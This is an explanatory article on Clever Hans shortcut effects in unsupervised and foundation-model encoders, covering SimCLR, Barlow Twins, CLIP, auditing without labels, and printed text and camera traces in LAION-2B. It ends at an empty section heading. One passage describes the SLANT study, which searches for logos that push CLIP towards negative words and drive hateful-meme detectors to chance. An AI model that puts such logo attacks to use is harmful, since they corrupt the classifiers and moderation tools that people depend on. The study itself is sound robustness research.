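# Clever Hans effects in unsupervised and foundation model representations

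## Pretrained encoders and the Clever Hans effect

A Clever Hans effect occurs when a machine-learning model gives the right output because of a cue unrelated to the task. Researchers first described it in classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, and have since found it in pretrained encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, into a list of numbers for other models to use. Developers usually train encoders on very large datasets without task-specific labels, and many models may then depend on the same encoder.

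### The horse and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers for his owner, Mr von Osten. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced this apparent ability to the questioners. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), they stooped very slightly after asking a question and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and Hans started and stopped tapping in response to those movements. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

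Clever Hans's answers were correct, so checking them could not have exposed his method. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the machine-learning version of the effect as another name for reliance on a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is an input feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but may not do so elsewhere. A core feature, by contrast, is one that makes the answer right. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), in the training data the probability of a label given only the cue is close to its probability given the whole input. A model that learns only the cue therefore scores well until it is tested on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

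The classic case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small local patterns to a simple classifier. The other was a deep neural network. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how reliably a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest) of 80.5% for the older model and 81.6% for the network.

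About a fifth of the horse photographs, however, carried a source tag, a line of copyright text at the bottom of the picture. The older model relied mainly on that tag. When the researchers removed it from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model's output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the network's output. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

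Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among the input features that produced it. For an image, the result is a heatmap with one value per pixel, and the values add up to the output. The simplest case is a linear model. If the score is 2 × a + 3 × b, and an input has a = 4 and b = 1, then a contributes 8 of the total 11 and b contributes 3. A deep network has many layers between pixels and score, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output. LRP splits the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the split layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Since each split preserves the total, an auditor can add up the values in any region, such as the corner with the tag, to get that region's share of the score.

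Gradient-based sensitivity maps instead measure how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. With either method, a bright corner on a heatmap only suggests that the model relies on that region. Cutting and pasting the tag confirmed that the model relied on it.

The deep network also used a spurious cue. To recognise aeroplanes, it relied partly on padding, the strip of repeated border pixels that fills a photograph out to a square, which in aeroplane pictures is mostly plain blue sky. But it relied far more on the objects themselves, and Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to its pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of labelled photographs. Pretraining seems to have protected the network in this case. Whether it does so in general depends on what the pretrained network has learned, which is harder to judge when it was trained without labels.

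### Embeddings and similarity

An input's embedding is the vector that an encoder produces for it. ResNet-50, a network common in this literature, produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers. Two inputs count as similar when their embeddings point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity starts from the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

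Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, and gives X-ray A the embedding (3, 1) and X-ray B the embedding (4, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. Dividing this by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.99 here. An X-ray C with embedding (1, 4) has a dot product of 7 with A and a cosine similarity of 0.54, so A is closer to B than to C.

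Now suppose that the number in front responds to printed lettering on the film and the other to the state of the lung. Of the 14 points of similarity between A and B, 12 come from the lettering. The two patients may well have the same disease, in which case the encoder has matched them correctly and for a bad reason. (Real embeddings are much less tidy than this. A single number seldom stands for a single thing, which is a large part of why such reliance is hard to spot.)

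### Training without task labels

Self-supervised training takes its learning signal from the data themselves. One widely used recipe is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It goes through the images in batches, and from each image it makes two altered views by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder turns every view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, shortens the embedding before the comparison. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this loss for each pair of views from the same image:

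loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two matching views, the sum runs over the similarities between one of them and every other view in the batch (including its partner), and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small only if a view is much more similar to its partner than to all the other views, which in a batch of 8,192 images means 16,382 views of other images. After training, the projection head is discarded and the encoder is kept.

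Training uses no labels, but the choice of alterations plays a similar role, because the encoder is rewarded for ignoring whatever the alterations change and can use whatever they leave alone. Chen and colleagues found that when cropping is the only alteration, two crops of one photograph tend to have a similar mix of colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. This gives the training task itself a shortcut, and they suspected that networks exploit it. No single alteration produced good embeddings, even when the network could match the views almost perfectly. The best pair of alterations was cropping combined with colour distortion.

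Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, also begin with two altered views of each image but do without the contest against other images. That creates a difficulty. An encoder that only has to give both views the same vector could give every image the same vector and be done. Their remedy is a square table C of correlations, computed across the batch, between each number in the vector for one view and each number in the vector for the other. The loss is

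Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ² (the second sum taken over i ≠ j)

and it pushes the diagonal of the table towards 1, so that each number survives the alterations, and everything off the diagonal towards 0, so that different numbers carry different information. The constant λ sets the balance. Both parts matter: in a shortened training run, the full loss led to 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the diagonal part alone to 57.3%, and the off-diagonal part alone to 0.1%, which is what guessing among a thousand classes would give.

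CLIP, a family of encoders from OpenAI, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N combinations of image and text. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so matching an image to its caption took fairly specific information about the image. Training therefore favors encoding any detail that helps identify the caption, including words printed in the picture. Radford and colleagues listed reading text among the abilities CLIP acquired.

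Whether learning from image and text pairs counts as "unsupervised" is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues noted that earlier papers had called such methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, and they preferred to call it supervision by natural language. For an audit, the important fact is that nobody labelled the images for the tasks the encoder would later be used for.

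Anomaly detection is another branch of unsupervised learning, and it uses only normal examples. A factory has thousands of pictures of sound bottles and few of broken ones, so the detector scores each new picture by how far it lies from the normal ones, and a threshold on this anomaly score separates "defective" from "sound". In a basic version, the score is the squared distance to the nearest normal example. If the normal examples sit at (1, 1) and (2, 1), a new item at (5, 5) lies at squared distances of 32 and 25, so its score is 25. Practical detectors often soften the minimum so that several near neighbours count. Some measure distances between raw pixels, while others, such as PatchCore, measure them between the features that a pretrained network computes for small patches of the image. Detectors of the second kind therefore also depend on an encoder that someone else trained.

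### Three ways to use an encoder

Linear probing is the least computationally demanding way to build on an encoder. The developer freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for some labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier on them, which learns one weight per embedding number for each class. Zbontar and colleagues got 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained on the labels from the start. Researchers also use a probe's accuracy as a proxy for the encoder's quality. A probe can reweight the numbers in an embedding but cannot recover information the embedding lacks.

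Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's own weights by continuing training on the labelled examples of the new task. This helps most when labels are scarce. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, or about 13 pictures per class, a fine-tuned Barlow Twins encoder reached 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained with labels alone reached 25.4%. Pretrained encoders are therefore useful in medicine, where labelled scans are expensive. PubMedCLIP, for instance, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, and developers can train diagnostic classifiers on its embeddings.

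The remaining method, zero-shot classification, needs no labelled examples of the task and works with encoders such as CLIP that handle both pictures and text. To sort photographs of pets, the developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet.", and embeds the prompts with the text encoder. A new photograph goes to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

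The wording of the prompt makes some difference, partly because class names can be ambiguous. "Boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one of them a bird. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates raised it by another 3.5. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the prompts in effect supply the weights of a linear classifier. A zero-shot classifier is therefore similar to a linear probe whose weights come from text instead of labelled examples, and it depends just as heavily on what the image encoder put into the embedding.

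### The question moves to encoders

For some years, almost all work on Clever Hans effects concerned supervised models like the horse classifier. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) studied anomaly detectors in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* and reported that the detectors often flagged the right items because of the wrong pixels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) then studied encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, who had worked on the horse classifier, co-wrote both studies. The later study examined SimCLR, Barlow Twins, CLIP and PubMedCLIP, and found, for example, that PubMedCLIP treated some X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them.

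An auditor cannot tell whether an encoder's feature is spurious without having some use in mind. A horse classifier has a stated task, and a copyright tag is plainly irrelevant to it, but an encoder has no such task. A downstream model, meaning any classifier or detector built on the embeddings, needs sensitivity to lettering if it has to read shop signs, but that sensitivity is a liability if the model has to diagnose pneumonia. Sensitivity to human faces helps in sorting holiday pictures but gets in the way of telling fish species apart when anglers keep turning up in the photographs.

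Flaws in pretrained encoders can also affect more models. A tag in one benchmark spoiled one classifier, whereas CLIP's reliance on text passed to PubMedCLIP through fine-tuning and can then pass to the diagnostic models that others train on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD described encoders in this position as "a single point of failure" in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*.

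## Why validation misses the problem when there are no labels

Developers usually validate a model by setting some data aside before training, then counting how often the trained model gets those examples right. This can miss a Clever Hans effect in any model, because the cue produces right answers. Validation misses more in an encoder trained without labels. The usual explanation combines several claims, some more convincing than others: that "spurious" has no meaning without a task, that the cue helps in training and is also present in held-out data, that the auditor has no class output or group labels, and that the errors appear later, in other people's applications.

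### A watermark that matches the class in 950 of 1,000 images

Suppose an archive holds 500 pictures of trucks and 500 of vans. One photo agency, which stamps a watermark on its pictures, supplied 475 of the trucks and 25 of the vans. A classifier that outputs "truck" when the watermark is present and "van" otherwise is right on 950 pictures. A classifier that relies on the shape of the vehicle and is right 92% of the time on every kind of picture would score lower on this archive.

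| Group | Pictures | Watermark classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks with the watermark | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Trucks without it | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Vans without it | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Vans with it | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 92% |

A developer who goes by the overall score picks the watermark classifier. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, reverses the choice, because the watermark classifier gets 0% and the other gets 92%. But computing it requires knowing the class of every picture and whether the picture has the watermark. Collecting more pictures from the same archive would only measure the 95% more precisely. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations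 as the training data.

An encoder trained on the archive without labels might place pictures with the watermark close together. An auditor might then check whether pairs that the encoder places close together show the same kind of vehicle. Two watermarked pictures drawn at random do so about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so the pairs would look fine.

### "Spurious" needs a task

The standard definitions of spurious correlations and groups depend on labels. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not really predict that label, and a group as a pair of one label and one attribute. Without labels, neither definition applies, even to an obvious artifact such as the lettering on an X-ray.

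*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines how 287 papers use the word "spurious". Only 12 relied on the statistician's sense, a correlation that is not causal. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not something a person would use (53), with some papers giving more than one reason. These four reasons all presuppose some use for the model. One of the paper's examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench. The person counts as background more because the benchmark has a class for the fish and none for anglers than because of anything in the picture.

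*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious features in unlabelled data as those that occur with the core features in most training examples but are not useful for downstream tasks. This definition still depends on the downstream tasks.

Even traces of image compression and camera settings, which people can barely see, can be useful for some tasks. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that sensitivity to such traces partly explains why some encoders are good at telling AI-generated images from photographs. This dependence on the task matters less for a specialised encoder. Someone auditing PubMedCLIP can fairly assume that its users care about the patient and not the lettering on the film, and a rough list of likely tasks is often enough to start with.

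### The cue lowers the loss, and held-out data contain it too

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* that self-supervised training is also vulnerable to spurious correlations, even though it has no labels for a cue to predict. When two features nearly always occur together, an encoder can reach a low loss by representing the easier one and neglecting the other.

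Hamidieh and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the altered views that self-supervised training compares. They trained a classifier to tell two groups of images apart, applied the usual alterations to the images, and counted the classifier's errors. They took an error to mean that the alteration had made one group look like the other. On all four datasets they measured, the alterations confused different classes that shared a cue more often than they confused images of one class with different cues. Training then tends to group images by cue. In their simplified mathematical model, this misleads a downstream linear classifier even when all the groups are the same size, so balancing the data would not necessarily fix the problem.

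Stojnić and colleagues ran a clean test of validation on held-out data, though with labels. They recompressed ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one combination to each class, and varied how often an image got its class's setting rather than a random one. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule. Accuracy on the original test images fell once the link was strong. A developer with only the matching test set would have seen the model improve.

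A similar effect appeared in CLIP-style training on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images. The correlation between camera settings and caption topics was strong in one set, at its natural level in another, and weak in the third. (Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.) The encoder trained on the strongly correlated set was the worst at recognising ordinary ImageNet classes, and differences in camera type interfered most with its measure of image similarity.

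Unlabelled training does leave some trace of the images that break a pattern. Zhu and colleagues also trained SimCLR on small pictures in which 95% of the images had a type of noise matched to their class, close to the proportion in the watermark example. The two views of an image became similar more slowly for the images that broke the pattern, and they therefore showed the slow images to the encoder more often. An auditor would find this trace hard to use, however, since an image may also be slow because it is cluttered or unusual, and someone who has downloaded a finished encoder cannot go back and watch it train.

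### No class output to explain and no groups to score

Most attribution methods start from one chosen output, such as the score for "horse", but an encoder has no such output. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a cancer model whose two outputs are the probabilities of death with and without treatment, so a doctor knows which one to ask about. The numbers in an embedding have no known meaning to guide that choice. Explaining each output of a ResNet-50 encoder separately would give 2,048 heatmaps per image, with no reason to prefer any of them.

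They get round the lack of a class output by weighting the heatmap for each number in the embedding by that number, then adding the heatmaps up. The X-ray in the earlier example has embedding (3, 1), where the first number responds to lettering and the second to the lung. With a baseline of zero, the heatmap for the first number adds up to 3 and gets weight 3, and the heatmap for the second adds up to 1 and gets weight 1. The combined map adds up to 10, the squared length of the embedding, and 9 of that falls on the lettering. The auditor still has to decide whether 9 out of 10 is bad, which depends on the task.

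Missing group labels are a harder problem. Several methods train robust classifiers without them, but Hamidieh and colleagues note that all still need group labels for model selection. Delzer and Bender found the labels hard to replace, because hand annotation is often infeasible and an automatic tool that clusters heatmaps worked poorly when the minority groups were very small. Even correct labels may not be enough, because a validation set of 100 pictures from the archive would contain about 5 that break the pattern, and one lucky guess would change the accuracy on those 5 by 20 points.

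### The error appears in someone else's application

The developer has the pretraining data but no particular task to test the encoder on, and the people who apply it to specific tasks have usually never seen those data. A hospital that validates its classifier on its own labelled scans will get a high score if those scans carry the familiar lettering. The problem appears when the classifier is used with a new scanner or at a second hospital. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that the flaw may affect all downstream tasks.

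A classifier may inherit a flaw from its encoder, but it does not always do so. A linear probe can give a cue almost no weight if its training examples do not favour it, and the measured losses are often moderate. For example, pasting a logo onto every truck picture cut the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Suppression of a useful feature is worse than amplification of a misleading one. If the encoder has barely represented the fish in its images, no probe can recover that information, and every fish classifier built on the encoder has the same disadvantage. Kauffmann and colleagues add that a known flaw can persist because retraining a large encoder is expensive and releases are infrequent.

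### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. In a disentangled representation, each number tracks one underlying factor, so one number might track lettering and another lung disease.

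A small case gives the idea. Let a be the amount of lettering and b the state of the lung, and let them vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, although each mixes lettering with lung. Any collection of X-rays that could have come from a and b could equally have come from u and v, so an algorithm that receives only the X-rays has no grounds for recovering one pair rather than the other. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors and to other distributions, and there are always infinitely many such mixtures.

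The result concerns separating the factors and does not prove that a given cue is undetectable. It also covers only independent factors, whereas a watermark is correlated with its class, although the researchers expect a similar result for correlated factors. They say that separating the factors may still be possible in practice, since real data have structure that a method can exploit.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports experiments on more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven simple image datasets whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors, and no score computed without labels reliably identified the good models. Since these were small networks that compress and rebuild images, the experiments provide little direct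 evidence about CLIP or SimCLR.

Training on pairs of views of the same image supplies one of the missing assumptions. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, such pairs identify the part of the image that the alterations leave unchanged. But the proof doesn't guarantee that features within that part can be separated from one another, so a watermark that survives cropping and colour changes would be grouped with the truck.

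### Labels alone do not settle it either

Supervised models can have the same problem. The copyright tags on the horse pictures went unnoticed for almost a decade in a fully labelled benchmark. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turned this reply into a theorem: inputs and labels by themselves cannot determine which feature is spurious. In their example, feature X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature X₂ 85% of the time. Here are two ways that could come about:

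- The label really follows X₁, at a steady 75%. X₂ merely accompanies the label, 80% of the time at one site and 90% at another.
- The label really follows X₂, at a steady 85%. X₁ merely accompanies the label, 80% of the time at one site and 70% at the other.

When data from two equally large sites are pooled, they are identical whichever feature is spurious. Knowing which site each example came from would identify the spurious feature, because only its agreement changes between sites.

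Lin and colleagues then tried this on coloured digits. One method that infers the sites reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when they swapped the roles of shape and colour. A method given the true sites reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Explanation methods do not make up for what validation misses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training data and tested three kinds of explanation on the resulting models. The explanations were ineffective at detecting cues the user did not already know about, especially cues such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use.

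The sceptic is largely right, but labels do help. They define a task, so a prediction can be wrong, and they let someone examine the errors. In the watermark example, a labelled validation set reveals 50 mistakes, and an auditor who compares them has a fair chance of noticing that every truck among them lacks the watermark and every van has it. Without labels, the auditor couldn't pick out those 50 pictures. Labels lose this advantage if the watermark accompanies its class in all 1,000 pictures, because then there are no mistakes to examine.

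### What an auditor can use instead

The similarity between the embeddings of two inputs is the most direct substitute for a class output. Because it is a single number, attribution can divide it among the input features, and the auditor can judge whether the features responsible are a good reason to call the two images alike. Kauffmann and colleagues found the lettering problem in PubMedCLIP this way, without class labels or records of where the scans came from. The method still relies on human judgement, but judging one pair at a time is easier than listing every cue in advance.

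Records of where the data came from, such as a date, location, hospital or camera model, are often easy to get and can serve the same purpose as the sites in Lin and colleagues' example. Kauffmann and colleagues' X-ray results had an accuracy of 88.6%, and only splitting them by source exposed a 40% false positive rate. Researchers can also use these records to test the encoder before any downstream model exists. Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict camera or compression settings from frozen embeddings. Accuracy well above chance shows that the embeddings contain traces of those settings, but not that the traces affect similarity judgements.

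To find out whether image processing interferes with recognition, the auditor has to change the inputs. Stojnić and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours under two conditions. In the first, a test picture shared its processing only with pictures of its own class, and in the second, only with pictures of the other classes. The content was the same in both, so the gap in accuracy measures how much processing interferes with recognition. The test needs some labelled pictures, but they need not come from the encoder's training data.

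A controlled change tests only the cue that the auditor thought to change. This matters less for low-level traces, because when Stojnić and colleagues trained networks with compression tied to class, the networks also came to encode more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which they had not tied to class.

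## Checking the pretraining data and objective for likely shortcuts

The encoder's training data and objective are good places to look for suspected cues to test in an audit. The data is not always public. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP, but the LAION project published LAION-2B, about 2 billion web images with captions, and many open CLIP models were trained on it.

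### Printed text in LAION-2B

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, audited the whole of LAION-2B for one suspect, printed words. (They are a different team from the one behind *ZIN*.) The procedure would work for other cues too:

1. Cluster the images. They used CLIP embeddings to sort the images into 4,000 groups and ranked each group by CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and its caption's. A person can then get an idea of the corpus by looking at the top of each group.
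2. Detect the text. A text-spotting network found and read the words in every image.
3. Match it with the caption. They computed the share of caption words that also appear in the image. If the caption is "vintage wine poster print" and the image shows "vintage wine 1962", the share is two out of four.
4. Remove the text by painting over it with colours from the surrounding pixels.
5. Score the altered image against the same caption.

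The text spotter found text in 54.6% of the images. The share of caption words that appeared in the image was 15.4% with exact matching and 30.5% when allowing for small misreadings by the spotter. About 664 million images, a third of the corpus, shared at least one exact word with their captions. Every cluster contained images with text, and the text-heavy clusters included book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides.

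Painting over the text in images lowered their mean CLIP score from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting also damages the image, so as a control, Lin and colleagues painted over patches shaped like the text in other images. The control scored 0.326. Damage therefore explains about 0.010 of the drop, and losing the words explains the other 0.029. Nearly all of that 0.029 comes from words that match the caption, since painting out only those gave 0.299.

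These differences are larger than they look because CLIP scores occupy a narrow range. Images with no text at all averaged 0.322. Some images scored higher without their text, and in those cases the text, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, was unrelated to the caption.

### When CLIP filters the data for the next CLIP

LAION's builders discarded every pair that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28. This filter favors captions that repeat words printed in the image. Suppose a book cover and a holiday photograph each have a loosely fitting caption that would score 0.26 if CLIP ignored printed text. The book's caption repeats the title on the cover, which raises its score to 0.29, so only the book cover is kept. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining pairs sees more examples that reward reading text in images, and it may be used to filter the next corpus.

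Two comparisons fit this account. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured the similarity between each image and its word. The mean was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open model trained on LAION-2B. They also audited Conceptual 12M, a smaller corpus filtered with rules instead of CLIP scores. Only 37.1% of its images contained text, and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the image (16.8% with the looser matching).

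The filter only partly explains the effect, because web captions often repeat the words in a picture even without filtering. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered image-caption pairs from the web scored 0.338 on the word test, higher than OpenAI's CLIP.

### What the text does to an encoder

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B to test how text in the images affects the models. With 12 million image-caption pairs, a vision transformer reached 31.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when trained on a random sample, 37.0% when no image contained text, and 12.9% when every image did.

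The harm comes mostly from captions that repeat the text in the image. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs and a ResNet-50, every image contained text but none of it matched the caption, and accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% for a random sample. When every caption word appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. The encoder can match such pairs by recognizing the text alone, so training does little to teach it what objects look like.

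A high CLIP score is a poor guide to good data. In another set of subsets, Lin and colleagues grouped images by how much their score fell when the text in them was removed. The group whose scores did not fall had a mean CLIP score of 0.319, and a ResNet-50 trained on it reached 18.1% accuracy. The group whose scores fell most had a higher mean score, 0.376, but a ResNet-50 trained on it reached only 0.9%.

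Some tasks still require a model to read text in images. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, another image-text model, on 3 million pairs. On questions about the text in a picture, it scored 19.1% when trained only on images with text and 13.7% when trained only on images without. On general questions about pictures, it did better when trained on images without text, scoring 71.2% against 68.9%. Removing all the text therefore favours some downstream tasks over others.

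### Masking text instead of discarding images

Discarding every image with text also wastes useful pictures. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand according to what in the image matched the caption. To estimate the value of each kind, they started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added imitations of one kind at a time, and measured how accuracy on a ten-class test changed per million pairs added.

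| What matches the caption | Share of the 500 pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The picture; no text in the image | 46.7% | +0.23 |
| The picture; unrelated text in the image | 9.8% | +0.24 |
| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% | +0.27 |
| Only the text | 20.7% | −0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.7% | −0.80 |

For pretraining on image-caption pairs, a photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" is as useful as one with a blank label. A pair whose caption matches only the text in the image is about as harmful as one with the wrong caption, and removing it helps roughly three times as much as adding a good pair.

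Their filter, T-MARS, is designed to remove those pairs. It locates the text without reading it, which takes far less compute, and fills each text region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then computes the CLIP score of each masked image and drops the lower-scoring half of the corpus. The encoder trains on the unmasked versions of the remaining images. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet after this filter, 26.3% without extra filtering, and 25.7% when the researchers kept the half with the highest CLIP scores on unmasked images. On the 128-million-pair pool of DataComp, a benchmark for data filtering, accuracy was 33.0% with T-MARS and 27.3% with a CLIP-score filter.

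The filter makes many mistakes. Of the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched, but also 50 of the 96 in which both matched and 76 of the 234 with no text. On DataComp's retrieval tasks, which involve finding the right image for a caption or the reverse, it did worse than the CLIP-score filter (29.4 against 32.8).

### Logos and watermarks

Text detectors miss logos that consist of shapes and colours. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) built a method for finding logos that a model associates with a target such as traffic lights. They collected about 87,000 logos by taking the 1% of Conceptual 12M images that best fit prompts describing logos. They then pasted each logo into the top-left corner of the test photographs and counted how often the model predicted "traffic light". They kept the 50 most effective logos, and a person removed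 any that actually depicted a traffic light, which took less than two minutes per target.

CLIP chose the negative word from pairs such as "greedy" and "generous" nearly 100% of the time with up to four of the strongest logos in the corners of a portrait. The strongest logos also reduced the accuracy of two out of three hateful-meme detectors built on CLIP to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Logos drawn at random from the same collection had little effect.

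The search picked the worst cases from 87,000 candidates, so these results don't measure how often ordinary pictures contain a harmful logo. They also don't show that CLIP learned the associations from its training corpus. It probably learned to connect the Apple logo with iPods from captions, but several of the "traffic light" logos have a traffic light's colours. To distinguish learned associations from visual resemblance, an auditor would have to check the corpus captions of images that contain the logo.

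Watermarks have caused the same problem. Qraitem and colleagues describe an earlier finding that models from ResNet-50 to CLIP use a Chinese watermark as a cue for the ImageNet class "carton". Researchers found this cue by hand, and a later team tried watermarks in Arabic, Latin and Hindi on other classes. Stojnić and colleagues mention that pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION also commonly carry watermarks. An encoder could therefore learn the cue from web images and do well on ImageNet partly because of it, so its score would not reveal the flaw.

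### Camera and compression traces

Many image files record their compression settings and the make of the camera, so an auditor can check whether these go with particular subjects, even though a person browsing clusters will not notice them. Stojnić and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two ways of sorting the images are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. In the archive of trucks and vans described earlier, where the watermark matches the class in 950 of 1,000 pictures, V between watermark and class is 0.9.

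About 40 million images in a re-release of LAION-2B have camera records. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew the three sets of 6.4 million images mentioned earlier. In the natural sample, V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. To strengthen the link, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. To weaken it, they reduced every topic to the size of the rarest one for that combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

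Recognition of ordinary ImageNet classes was best, and interference from camera type tended to be lowest, at 0.166. It was less clear how easily a linear classifier could read the camera settings from the embeddings, so an auditor should not rely on that test alone.

The same pattern appears in ImageNet, where V between compression settings and class is much lower, at 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version and 0.067 for the 21,000-class version. Networks of four designs encoded more about the settings after training on the larger version, and the settings interfered more with recognition. But the two versions differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

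Altering images during training can remove part of the signal. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels, adding blur made the network less sensitive to compression and resizing but hardly affected its sensitivity to cameras. Combining colour changes, blur and conversion to grey greatly reduced both. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder among the least sensitive to these traces, uses the same combination. The alterations also improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%.

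Replacing the photographs with generated images is less promising. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images that were all compressed in the same way, and these networks still encoded about as much information about image processing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently reproduced the processing traces in its own training data.

### What the objective rewards

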